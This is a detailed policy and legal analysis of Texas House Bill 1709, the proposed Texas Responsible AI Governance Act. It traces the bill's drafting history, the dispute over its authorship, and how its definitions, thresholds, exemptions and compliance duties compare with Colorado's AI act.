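# Texas House Bill 1709 as filed: its rules for high-risk AI and their Colorado model

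## How the bill was written and who shaped it

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, filed House Bill 1709 (HB 1709), the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), on 23 December 2024. Its main aim was to protect people from discrimination when companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. According to BillTrack50's tracking page *TX HB1709* (2024), the bill went to a House committee on 14 March 2025 and died when the session ended on 2 June. On the day of the referral, Capriglione filed HB 149, a much narrower bill under the same name, which became law.

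Much of HB 1709 resembles SB 24-205, a law Colorado had adopted seven months earlier, and the resemblance set off an argument over who had really written the Texas bill. The two texts share most of the terms needed to follow that argument.

### Risk-based regulation and its vocabulary

Both states took a risk-based approach: the legislature sorts AI systems by the harm they could do in use and saves its heavier rules for the more dangerous ones. As Meyer (2025) observed in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, both arguably owe that approach to the European Union's AI Act. In HB 1709 the sorting depends on what a system helps to decide. A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, something on a list that includes employment, housing, insurance, education, health care and financial services. A system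 that makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in it, counts as high-risk. (The two states disagree about how much weight makes a factor "substantial", and a great deal hangs on that.)

The bill aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful discrimination against a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. It can be unintentional. The Associated Press article *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) mentions one system that failed to assess Black patients accurately and another that marked down women's résumés when filtering job applications. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the AP that such bias is to be expected unless someone deliberately acts to prevent it.

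HB 1709 divides responsibility among developers, deployers and distributors. Suppose a bank uses a software company's program to decide on loans, an example adapted from a letter that the trade association BSA (2024) sent to Capriglione. The software company is the developer because it built the program, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the program. A distributor is any other business that puts the program on the market, a role that the Colorado act lacks. The bill separates developers from deployers because they know different things. As BSA pointed out, a developer can describe the training data but usually cannot see what a customer does with the product, while the deployer sees the outputs and hears the complaints.

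All three would have owed consumers reasonable care, meaning the steps a prudent party would take to prevent foreseeable harm. The deployer would also have had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. The software industry could accept this requirement partly because companies already write similar documents under privacy laws. Labor unions and some academics liked it much less because it leaves companies to report on themselves.

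### Colorado's act and the lawmakers behind it

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the bill cleared the legislature four weeks later, on the last day of the session, by 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Rodriguez could move that fast because he started from an existing text. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported that he borrowed heavily from Democratic Senator James Maroney's SB 2 in Connecticut. Maroney's bill had died the day before Colorado's passed, after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it.

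Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act "with reservations" on 17 May. In a letter to lawmakers, he complained of "a complex compliance regime" and urged them to improve the law before companies' duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Colorado postponed those duties, then replaced the act in May 2026 before they took effect.

Maroney and Rodriguez got to know each other while each was working on a data-privacy law. Maroney concluded that legislators were too isolated in their own states. *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reported that he told a conference audience that common definitions would make compliance easier for companies. This led to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, in which more than 60 lawmakers began meeting in September 2023. A little over a year later, the group had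 more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank funded mostly by the private sector, convened and administered the group. A steering committee chose the topics. Future of Privacy Forum (2024) listed its eleven members: Maroney as chair, nine other legislators, including Rodriguez and Capriglione, and an official of California's privacy agency. Three of the legislators were Republicans. Meetings alternated between open sessions with outside speakers and closed ones for lawmakers and staff, all under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. Bethany Abbate also addressed the group in January 2025 on behalf of SIIA, a trade association for software companies (Abbate, 2025, *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*).

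The group's own descriptions differ on whether its purpose was to write bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's question-and-answer page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, gives the purpose as shared understanding and disclaims any aim of advancing particular proposals. But in late 2024 some sixty members, including Capriglione, Maroney and Rodriguez, signed an open letter, published by IAPP, announcing that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and would release draft models by early January. Under both documents, a model bill from one member implies no endorsement by any other, so the group could spread a text widely without anyone having voted for it.

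Spread it did. MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), from a firm that tracks state legislation, described members planning bills on the Colorado and Connecticut pattern in at least a dozen states. The best-known of them did badly:

- Connecticut SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2024 but never got a vote in the House, and a new version failed in 2025, again for want of Lamont's support.
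- Virginia HB 2094, from the steering committee member Michelle Maldonado, passed the legislature, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.
- New Mexico HB 60 died in the 2025 session.
- New York S 1169, from Senator Kristen Gonzalez, also of the steering committee, did not become law in 2025, although Assembly Democrats introduced a companion bill that June.

### How the Texas text came about

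Capriglione began work before the Colorado bill existed. On 22 January 2024 he issued a request for information, asking the public how Texas should regulate AI. By the 15 March deadline he had 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, non-profits and academics. In April the speaker of the Texas House made him chairman of a new select committee on AI, which held its first hearing on the 29th. On 14 May he presented the results of the request and a plan for a bill at a stakeholder meeting.

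His slides for that meeting, Capriglione's *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024), are the best evidence of his aims. He listed bias and discrimination among the threats of AI, along with privacy breaches, economic disruption and "the loss of truth". But most of his case for a comprehensive state law was about what would happen without one. "We know the federal government cannot and will not act", he wrote, and he expected a patchwork of small bills and local rules to fill the gap. He added that lawmakers had waited thirty years for privacy legislation "and regretted it". He also thought that settled rules would attract investment, and he wanted Texas to be the global center of AI. His argument was more about business than civil rights, so it is a little surprising that the bill took the form of an anti-discrimination law.

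According to Capriglione's summary, the respondents broadly agreed that rules should cover only high-risk uses, that developers and deployers should have different duties, and that private individuals should not be able to sue. They disagreed about which uses were high-risk, who should bear the cost of compliance, and the merits of existing legislation, for which he gave the Colorado bill and the EU's AI Act as examples. BSA's letter, for example, recommended focusing on decisions about housing, employment, credit, education, health care and insurance. It also recommended risk-management programs, impact assessments and separate treatment of developers and deployers. The letter contains most of the basic structure of HB 1709 and predates the bill's first public draft by seven months.

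Capriglione's plan of 14 May would have required annual safety reports from developers of models with "systemic risk", defined as those that outperform the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. HB 1709 has no such category. The bill kept other parts of the plan, including an exemption for small businesses, a period for companies to fix violations and a ban on local AI ordinances. The plan's slides also included a promise of "no rulemaking", which respondents had wanted too, but the filed bill would have created a council with power to adopt rules.

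Capriglione had hoped to circulate a first draft over the summer and file in November. Instead, he emailed a 41-page draft to stakeholders on 28 October and, according to GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, asked for comments by 18 November. He said more than 300 experts and others had contributed, and Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025* quoted him calling the result a "uniquely Texan framework". Texas Scorecard reported that he told a panel that November at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, that it was hard to write a bill everybody liked.

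The bill Capriglione filed in December stayed close to the October draft. The Texas Civil Justice League, a business group, had sent detailed comments and was disappointed at how little had changed. The one exception was that Capriglione had removed individuals' right to sue, as every business group that responded had asked. He made other changes that favored business, such as a stricter test for when a system counts as high-risk and yearly instead of twice-yearly impact assessments.

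Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who filed HB 1709, wanted other states to copy it. In autumn 2024 he spoke of an obligation to create "a red state model, that other states can go and look at", according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025). Republican states had already passed lighter versions of privacy laws that began in Democratic states. But it is doubtful that HB 1709 was lighter than Colorado's law. It exempted small businesses, but it also regulated distributors, which Colorado's law did not, and banned some uses of AI outright.

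Besides its rules on high-risk systems, the filed text of Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* contains outright bans and enforcement powers for the attorney general. One chapter creates a "sandbox" in which companies could test AI systems for up to 36 months with some rules lifted, and another creates the Artificial Intelligence Council, attached to the governor's office. The rest of the bill amends older laws. Changes to the state's privacy act would have given consumers a right to know whether an AI system uses their personal data and a right to opt out of the sale of that data for AI. A change to the biometrics law would have let developers train AI on face and voice records, provided they did not do so to identify particular people. The Texas Workforce Commission would have run a grant program for AI training in companies, schools and colleges. State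 agencies would have had to include AI systems in their technology inventories, and the periodic reviews of whether an agency should continue to exist would have taken its use of AI into account.

### The dispute over authorship

Even before TRAIGA, articles accused Maroney and Capriglione of peddling bills written by industry. In April 2024, Maroney replied that industry was spending money to defeat the legislation, Bedayn and colleagues reported, and he pointed to a trade association that had bought advertisements against it.

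Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, analyzed the October draft in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He traced it to the multistate working group and to the Future of Privacy Forum, which he placed behind the group. He asserted that "a well-funded, sophisticated organization" had drafted the bill's core, citing as evidence that four members of the group's steering committee, including Capriglione, had produced very similar bills within a year. After the filing, he repeated the claim in a post that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, this time describing the Forum as a progressive non-profit determined to import European technology law. The alleged connection was damaging for a Republican bill in the winter of Donald Trump's return to office.

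The Future of Privacy Forum responded in a statement on 25 February 2025. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that the Forum "did not play any role in the Texas AI bill" and had taken no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which Trump's agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, used to lead. The statement also announced the Forum's withdrawal from the working group, to keep misperceptions about the group from damaging the Forum's other work.

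Three weeks later, MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) reported that Capriglione had worked closely with the group and that his original bill followed many key features of Maroney's SB 2. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* likewise described HB 1709 as borrowing from a framework that came out of the group.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ball treated two claims as one, that the bill drew on the group's shared language and that the Forum drafted it. MultiState and Pluribus News support the first. Ball offered only inference for the second, and he acknowledged that he could find little about who had taken part in the group's work. The Forum's denial covers only its own role. Capriglione could still have borrowed from Maroney and Rodriguez, who sat with him on the steering committee, and a bill that borrowed from Connecticut could still have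 been finished in Austin. The Forum was also defending its reputation, so its account of the Texas Public Policy Foundation's role would be more credible if another source confirmed it. The foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* credited years of work by Capriglione and "hundreds of stakeholders".

The wording of the October draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, is good evidence of copying. The draft defines high-risk systems by whether they are a "contributing factor" in a decision, but its list of what developers must report uses the phrase "a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". This is Colorado's formula, and the draft does not define the term. It looks as if somebody pasted the text and did not finish adapting it. On his slides of 14 May, Capriglione included "education enrollment" and "employment opportunities"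 in the list of consequential decisions, which he attributed to Texas's own privacy act. By October these had become "education enrollment or an education opportunity" and "employment or an employment opportunity", exactly as in the enrolled Colorado act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Slides abbreviate, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Still, the impact-assessment provisions are also nearly identical, and it is very hard to believe that the Texas drafters worked without the Colorado text or a close relative of it.

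The overlap with the Colorado act does not identify the bill's drafters. By October 2024 that act had been public for five months, and a legislator's aide, a lobbyist or a think tank could have copied from it. Some of the overlap may not come from Colorado. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" was already in the privacy act that Capriglione had guided through the Texas House in 2023. The October draft's definition of an AI system came from a European Union expert group by way of an existing Texas statute, according to the *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) of the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies.

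Ball's inference has another problem. From the start, Maroney had wanted common definitions from the group, so its members would be likely to file similar bills whether the Forum drafted them, the legislators did, or each office worked from the last state's text. Distinguishing these possibilities would require dated drafts or correspondence, and neither side produced any.

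## Which AI systems and decisions the bill covered

HB 1709 applied most of its duties only to high-risk AI systems, so a company would first have had to work out whether it had one. Under the definitions in section 551.001, it would have had to determine, in order, whether the product was an AI system, whether it bore on a consequential decision about a consumer, whether it was a substantial factor in that decision, and, if so, whether an exclusion applied. The Colorado act follows the same order, but its definitions differ at every step.

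### AI systems and consequential decisions

Capriglione's filed bill defines an AI system as one that uses statistical models trained on data, through machine learning or a similar technique, to do work that would normally take human intelligence or perception. Colorado's law is broader and covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A lender's scorecard that an employee wrote by hand, with ten points for a steady job and five for owning a home, is not an AI system under HB 1709 because it was not trained on data. In Colorado, a lawyer could at least argue that it is one, depending on what "infers" means. Capriglione's October draft covered only systems capable of learning from the effects of their own earlier actions. Read literally, that would have excluded a credit model that its developer trained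 once and then left unchanged, which is presumably the kind of product he wanted to regulate.

Both states list education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services as fields for consequential decisions. Those eight are the whole of Colorado's list. HB 1709 has thirteen entries, and the additional five are:

- criminal justice, from case assessments and plea agreements to sentencing, parole and release
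- residential utilities
- transportation services
- "constitutionally protected services or products"
- elections and the voting process

The October draft had an even longer list. It included food, "surveillance or monitoring systems", and separate entries for electricity and water, which the filed bill combined as residential utilities. Dropping food was sensible because, under the draft, a supermarket that used AI to set prices for individual shoppers might have been making consequential decisions.

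The entry on constitutionally protected services and products is new in the filed bill, which does not define it. Guns and books are the obvious candidates, and a court would have had to decide whether the entry covered a gun dealer's customer screening, a bookseller's pricing or both. HB 1709 defines a deployer as "a person doing business in this state", which may not include public bodies such as parole boards. The entries on criminal justice and elections may therefore have mattered more to the companies that sell software to courts and election offices than to the courts and offices themselves.

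In Colorado, a decision must have a "material legal or similarly significant effect", while the filed Texas bill refers to a "material, legal, or similarly significant, effect". The comma after "material" seems to make a material effect enough, even if it is not a legal one. The October draft had no comma there, so this could be a mistake, but an attorney general inclined to sue could have used the broader reading.

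### Whether job applicants were consumers

The filed bill seems to contradict itself on employment. It lists employment among the consequential decisions, but a decision is consequential only if it affects a consumer. The bill defines a consumer as a Texas resident "acting only in an individual or household context" and excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". If a job applicant is acting in an employment context, the applicant is not a consumer, and the entry for employment covers almost nothing. The October draft and the Colorado act avoid this problem because both define a consumer simply as a resident of the state.

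One way to give the entry effect is to say that applicants are not yet employees and look for work on their own account. Hiring would then fall inside the definition, and only decisions about existing staff, such as promotions, would fall outside it. Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes part of it pointless, and section 551.101 calls for a broad construction of the chapter. However, most people would call a job application an employment context. The law firm Duane Morris found the same exclusion in HB 149, the narrower bill that became law, and concluded in *Texas New AI Law Is Now in Effect* that most of that law's consumer-facing obligations "don't directly apply to your workforce interactions". But HB 1709 names employment as a field it covers, so the reading that includes applicants is probably the better one for this bill, though an employer would have had a respectable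 argument against it.

The clash looks accidental. Privacy laws often exclude people acting at work, and HB 1709 takes its definition of personal data from the Texas privacy act, so the drafters may have brought in a privacy-law definition of "consumer" without checking it against their own list of consequential decisions. The definition would also have affected decisions outside employment. For example, a self-employed plumber who applies for a loan to buy a van is acting in a commercial context, so a refusal would count as a consequential decision under Colorado's law but not under HB 1709.

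### How much the AI output must matter

AI output is only one of several factors in most decisions about loans or jobs. The three texts set very different thresholds for how much that output must influence a decision for the system to be covered.

| Text | Term | Test |
|---|---|---|
| October draft | Contributing factor | Someone intends the factor "to be considered solely or with other criteria", or to overrule conclusions from other factors |
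| HB 1709 | Substantial factor | The factor is considered in the decision, is likely to alter the outcome, and is "weighed more heavily than any other factor" |
| Colorado act | Substantial factor | The factor assists in making the decision, is capable of altering the outcome, and comes from an AI system |

HB 1709's test is much narrower than those in the October draft and the Colorado act. It has three parts, all of which must be met, and the third requires the AI output to weigh more heavily than any other factor in the decision. The October draft would have covered an AI score that counted for one percent of a decision, as long as someone intended to consider it. Colorado's test is slightly stricter than the draft's because the output must be able to change the result, but the Colorado act also covers any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that serves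 as "a basis" for the decision.

A bank might rate loan applicants from 0 to 100 on an AI credit score, income, and a loan officer's assessment, and approve anyone with a weighted total of at least 60. If the AI score has a weight of 40%, income 35% and the officer's assessment 25%, both the Texas bill and the Colorado law cover the system, assuming the score is likely to change outcomes. If the bank then lowers the AI score's weight to 30% and raises income's to 45%, an applicant rated 70 on income and 60 by the officer gets 31.5 + 15 = 46.5 points from those two factors. The applicant needs another 13.5 points, which requires an AI score of at least 45. The Colorado law still covers the system because the AI score determines whether this applicant gets the loan. The Texas bill apparently does not, because income has more weight than the AI score.

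That conclusion is uncertain because HB 1709 does not explain how to measure weight. If nearly all applicants to the second bank score between 65 and 75 on income, while their AI scores range from 10 to 90, income changes their totals by at most 4.5 points and the AI score by as much as 24. The AI score would then decide far more cases than income, despite its lower official weight. A court could have looked at actual influence instead of the bank's formula, but the bill's phrase "weighed more heavily" fits the formula better.

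A company could also have avoided the bill without changing any of its decisions. The first bank could combine income and the officer's assessment into one factor called "underwriting", with a weight of 60%, and its 40% AI score would no longer be the heaviest. Where people decide without a formula, the company would only have to describe the human's judgment as decisive. Matt Scherer, a senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Meyer that companies could escape by assigning a human "to rubber-stamp algorithmic 'recommendations'". If the human really approves everything, the recommendation is the heaviest factor and the system should count as high-risk, but someone would have to prove that despite the company's paperwork.

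Scherer added that this was "exactly what happened" in New York City, whose Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain and publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weights the output "more than any other criterion in the set", or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. The second condition is very close to the Texas test, so the comparison is apt as far as the wording goes. Scherer's own organization, CDT (2022), had objected during the city's consultation that the rule was narrower than the law it interpreted, which covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

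The best evidence of what employers then did is *Null Compliance* (2024), for which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers some months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers with identical models could have different legal duties, depending on how much influence each gave the model. The investigators therefore could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law or used the exit that Scherer described. Some may have had no such tool, and some may not have heard of the law. Weak enforcement may also explain part of the result. A state audit of December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). New York's experience therefore shows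 that a heaviest-factor test makes avoidance easy to attempt and hard to detect, which is a somewhat weaker conclusion than Scherer's. The Texas attorney general could have demanded documents, a power the city department lacked, but only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

Commentators at the time often got the threshold wrong. In Meyer's article, Scherer says the October draft followed Colorado in using "contributing factor", but Colorado's term is "substantial factor", which it defines loosely. Three weeks after the filing, K&L Gates' *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers* (2025) still used "contributing factor" and told employers to expect impact assessments twice a year. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, linked to HB 1709 but also described the assessments as semiannual. The "contributing factor" wording and the semiannual schedule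 both come from the October draft, and Capriglione had changed them before filing. Fisher Phillips also called the Texas definitions broader than Colorado's, which is true of the list of decisions but plainly false of the substantial-factor test.

In Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*, Dean Ball overstated the bill's scope. He wrote that the paperwork would apply to any system that "could conceivably be used" as a substantial factor, but the definition covers a system that "is" one. His worry still has some basis, because a developer must give a deployer a written report before handing over a high-risk system, and so has to guess what the customer will do with it.

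### Excluded technologies and exempt companies

The Texas bill and its Colorado model both exclude a long list of ordinary technologies from the high-risk category, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and firewalls. The Texas list has nineteen entries and Colorado's has eighteen. The lists have very little effect and are probably there mainly to reassure companies that sell these products. Under both measures, a listed technology loses its exclusion if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, and a technology that does neither was never high-risk.

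HB 1709 and Colorado's law both exclude from the high-risk category software that only detects patterns in past decisions, provided it isn't intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Colorado also excludes systems meant for "a narrow procedural task", which HB 1709 does not. HB 1709 excludes the systems it bans outright because separate rules cover them.

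The two states differ most in which companies they exempt. HB 1709 exempts every small business, as the US Small Business Administration defines the term, from the entire chapter. The agency's limits vary by industry and can run to several hundred employees, so a manufacturer with 200 employees would normally have owed nothing under the bill. Colorado gives no exemption to small companies that develop high-risk systems, and only a partial one to deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees. These deployers need not write their own impact assessments, run a risk-management program or publish a statement about their systems, provided they use the system as the developer intended, do not train it on their own data, and give consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer supplied. They still owe consumers reasonable care, notice of the system's use, and an explanation and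 appeal after an adverse decision.

Large companies in regulated industries would have been better off in Colorado:

- Banks and credit unions comply automatically if regulators examine them under AI rules at least as strict as the act.
- Insurers comply automatically if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on the subject.
- Health-care providers covered by the federal health-privacy law are exempt for AI recommendations that a provider must act on and that are not high-risk.
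- The act does not apply to systems that a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, has approved.

HB 1709 has no general exemption of this kind. It would have reduced the overlap in places, for instance by accepting an impact assessment that a company had written under another law, if the scope was similar. It also would have required banks and insurers to take their state regulators' AI guidance into account. But a large Texas bank would still have been fully covered, while its Colorado competitor might have been exempt from Colorado's rules.

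The Texas bill had one exemption that Colorado's law lacked, for developers of open-source AI. The October draft required only a free and open-source license and public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and architecture. The filed bill also required information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many companies that publish their models' weights do not publish that much about their data, so they would not have qualified.

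Two requirements of the bill's open-source exemption would have been hard to meet together. The system had to be free for anyone to use "for any purpose", and its developer had to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use it as a high-risk system without substantial modifications. A license clause forbidding high-risk uses would have met the second requirement but violated the first. Developers would have had to rely on technical barriers instead, which are difficult to build into a general-purpose language model that anyone can download and ask to rank job applicants. The exemption would have best suited specialized models, which had the least need for it.

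### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

The duty of reasonable care in both states concerns algorithmic discrimination. Colorado defines this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. Its long list of these characteristics includes reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. The October draft had much the same definition without those two items. The filed bill dropped the list and the words "differential treatment or impact", and covered only "unlawful discrimination of a protected classification" in violation of state or federal law.

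The deleted words correspond to two legal ideas. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone but with markedly worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Null Compliance* explains that a common first check in employment is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. In the New York City rule's worked example, a résumé-screening tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), a ratio of 0.84, which is just above the threshold. The tool also advances 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and the ratio of their rate to that of white men is 0.79, just below the threshold. Advancing one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90,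 so a low ratio in a small group is a reason to look further but does not establish discrimination.

Disparate impact would still have counted under HB 1709 wherever another law prohibited it. Federal employment law, for example, prohibits it unless the employer can justify the practice. Where the other law forbids only intentional discrimination, disparate impact alone would not have been enough. Colorado's definition also includes the word "unlawful," so the practical difference may be small, but its wording at least makes clear to companies that impact matters. Ball was right that a company could face liability under HB 1709 without intending to discriminate, but he went too far in writing that "a negative effect of some kind" on a protected group would suffice. HB 149, by contrast, requires intent, as Duane Morris emphasized.

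Both states let companies test their own systems for bias without the test counting as discrimination. Colorado extends the same protection to systems used to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, but neither Texas text does.

### Whether existing law already covered the problem

If HB 1709 defines discrimination as whatever is already illegal, it is fair to ask why Texas needed the bill. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that federal and state discrimination laws "already apply to AI", so the bill would add "a third layer of regulation".

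Two cases support her first point, but less strongly than *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, states. The paper cites iTutorGroup as having established that existing federal law reaches AI hiring tools, and Workday as having extended liability to the vendor of such a tool. But iTutorGroup, an age discrimination case, ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent. *Null Compliance* notes that the software there rejected all older applicants automatically, so the case did not test the subtler problem of disparate impact. In Workday, a court conditionally certified a nationwide collective action, which lets the claims proceed together but does not decide them. Still, neither case suggests that an employer can escape discrimination law by handing the decision to software, and the filed definition is based on the assumption that it cannot.

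Omaar was right that HB 1709 prohibited no new kind of discrimination, but the bill did not duplicate existing law, which mostly acts after the harm. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, would typically need to pursue a complaint before it saw a company's selection rates, according to *Null Compliance*. A rejected applicant seldom has grounds to complain, because one rejection does not show how the system treats everyone else. Section 551.008 of the bill would have required developers and deployers to assess the risk of discrimination before deployment and adopt a policy for managing it, and section 551.006 would have required deployers to reassess that risk in a yearly impact assessment. General discrimination law does not ordinarily require these steps.

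The preventive duties, however, would have applied to fewer systems than the ban does. The bank that gives its AI score a weight of 30% remains liable if its lending is unlawfully discriminatory, but HB 1709 would not have required it to check for discrimination. Nor would the bill have required checks by any small business or, if the narrow reading of "consumer" had prevailed, by employers, whose hiring software is the best-known source of complaints about AI bias.

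## What developers, distributors and deployers had to do

Suppose a software company builds a tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100, a reseller markets it, and a large Texas retailer buys it and rejects every applicant who scores below 50. The score alone decides those cases, so the tool is high-risk under both HB 1709 and the Colorado act. (It is doubtful whether a job applicant is a consumer under the Texas bill, but assume a court would say yes.) HB 1709 would have imposed duties on all three companies and given the applicant a few rights.

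### Reasonable care and the presumption

The software company, the reseller and the retailer must all use reasonable care to protect the applicant from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The software company's duty covers only the tool's "intended and contracted uses", a limit the bill shares with Colorado's act. The reseller's and retailer's duties have no such limit. If the contract mentioned only hiring and the retailer used the scores to choose whom to lay off, the software company would probably not be responsible for any resulting discrimination.

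A company cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable care, so Section 551.106(f) creates a rebuttable presumption. If a company complied with its duties under the relevant part of the bill, a court must assume that it used reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise. The attorney general might do so by showing that a retailer completed every document but ignored repeated complaints from older applicants. Colorado has the same presumption for developers and deployers, who must also follow any rules that its attorney general adopts.

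Both presumptions are slightly circular because reasonable care is one of the duties a company must meet to qualify. A presumption would be useless if the company had to prove reasonable care first, so a court would probably have looked only at the specific duties.

### From the developer to the employer

Before handing over the tool, the software company must give the retailer a written High-Risk Report. It covers:

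- how the retailer should and should not use the tool
- known limitations that could lead to discrimination, and the tool's results on performance measures
- known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination
- the type of training data, in summary
- how the company managed that data and checked it for unlawful bias
- suitable principles, processes and personnel for the retailer's own risk policy

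The performance measures in the High-Risk Report must include accuracy, explainability, transparency, reliability and security, as set out in the Generative AI Profile of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A profile for generative AI is an odd standard for a tool that produces only a number. Colorado's act does not prescribe measures, but it requires the developer to describe how it evaluated the system before the sale and what it did to reduce the risk of discrimination. Colorado also lets developers withhold trade secrets from this documentation. HB 1709 allows trade secrets to be withheld from impact assessments and risk policies, but apparently not from the High-Risk Report.

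If the tool uses generative AI, the software company must also keep detailed records of the training data, which Colorado does not require. Meyer wrote that this appears to go beyond the EU's AI Act, which requires only summaries. The comparison is a little misleading because HB 1709 requires developers to keep the records but not to publish them.

When the software company has reason to believe that the tool violates the bill, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the reseller and the retailer. If it knows or should know that the tool presents a risk of discrimination, misuse of personal data or manipulation, it must investigate at once and write to the attorney general about the "non-compliance". Every hiring tool presents some risk of discrimination, so the bill, read literally, would require a letter about each one, though the word "non-compliance"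 suggests a narrower duty. Colorado does not require developers to recall a system. They must inform the attorney general and all known deployers within ninety days, but only after learning that a system has caused discrimination or, from their own testing, that it probably has.

Under HB 1709, the reseller would have had to withdraw, disable or recall the tool as soon as it knew or had reason to know of a violation, and inform the other companies. Dean Ball complained in *California Hold My Beer*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the October draft, that it was unclear how distributors such as Amazon's cloud business were supposed to watch for discrimination. The filed bill did not solve this problem. The software company would have owed its High-Risk Report to the retailer, not to the reseller, so the reseller would have had to protect applicants without any right to see the main document about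 the tool's risks.

The retailer must suspend the tool immediately if it has reason to know that the tool violates any requirement of the bill. The trigger is non-compliance, although Meyer describes it as a risk of discrimination. Most of the bill's requirements apply to companies, so it is unclear what makes a system non-compliant. If the software company left a page out of its High-Risk Report, the retailer would, on a strict reading, have to stop using the tool until the company supplied the page. The wording fits the EU's AI Act better because that law sets technical requirements for the systems themselves. Colorado does not expressly require suspension, but continuing to use a tool that discriminates would hardly be reasonable care.

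Section 551.009 turns a reseller or an employer into a developer, with a developer's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk

A retailer that bought a chatbot to draft emails and then used it to rank job applicants would become a developer because it changed the chatbot's purpose. This rule closely follows Article 25 of the EU's AI Act. The October draft, like the European law, let companies use a contract to reassign the duties that came with rebranding a system, but the filed bill removed that option. Colorado treats companies that substantially modify a system as developers but has no rule about rebranding.

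### Impact assessments

The retailer must write an impact assessment every year and within ninety days after a substantial modification of the tool becomes available. It may hire a contractor to do this, and one assessment may cover several comparable systems. It must keep every assessment and the related records for at least three years after it last uses the tool. These rules all match Colorado's act.

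An assessment has eight parts, each of which the retailer must complete as far as the information is reasonably available to it:

1. the tool's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits
2. any known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them
3. the categories of data that go in, and the outputs
4. the categories of data the retailer used to customize the tool, if any
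5. any metrics used to evaluate performance, and known limitations
6. transparency measures, including what the retailer tells consumers
7. monitoring and safeguards after deployment
8. cybersecurity measures and threat modeling, which means working out how someone might attack the system

The first seven items repeat Colorado's list almost word for word. Colorado's sixth item refers to telling consumers that the system "is in use when the high-risk artificial intelligence system is in use". Capriglione's October draft copied this clumsy phrase exactly, but the filed bill has a tidier version. The cybersecurity item is not in Colorado's list, though it was already in the October draft. It has little to do with discrimination unless an attacker could tamper with the scores.

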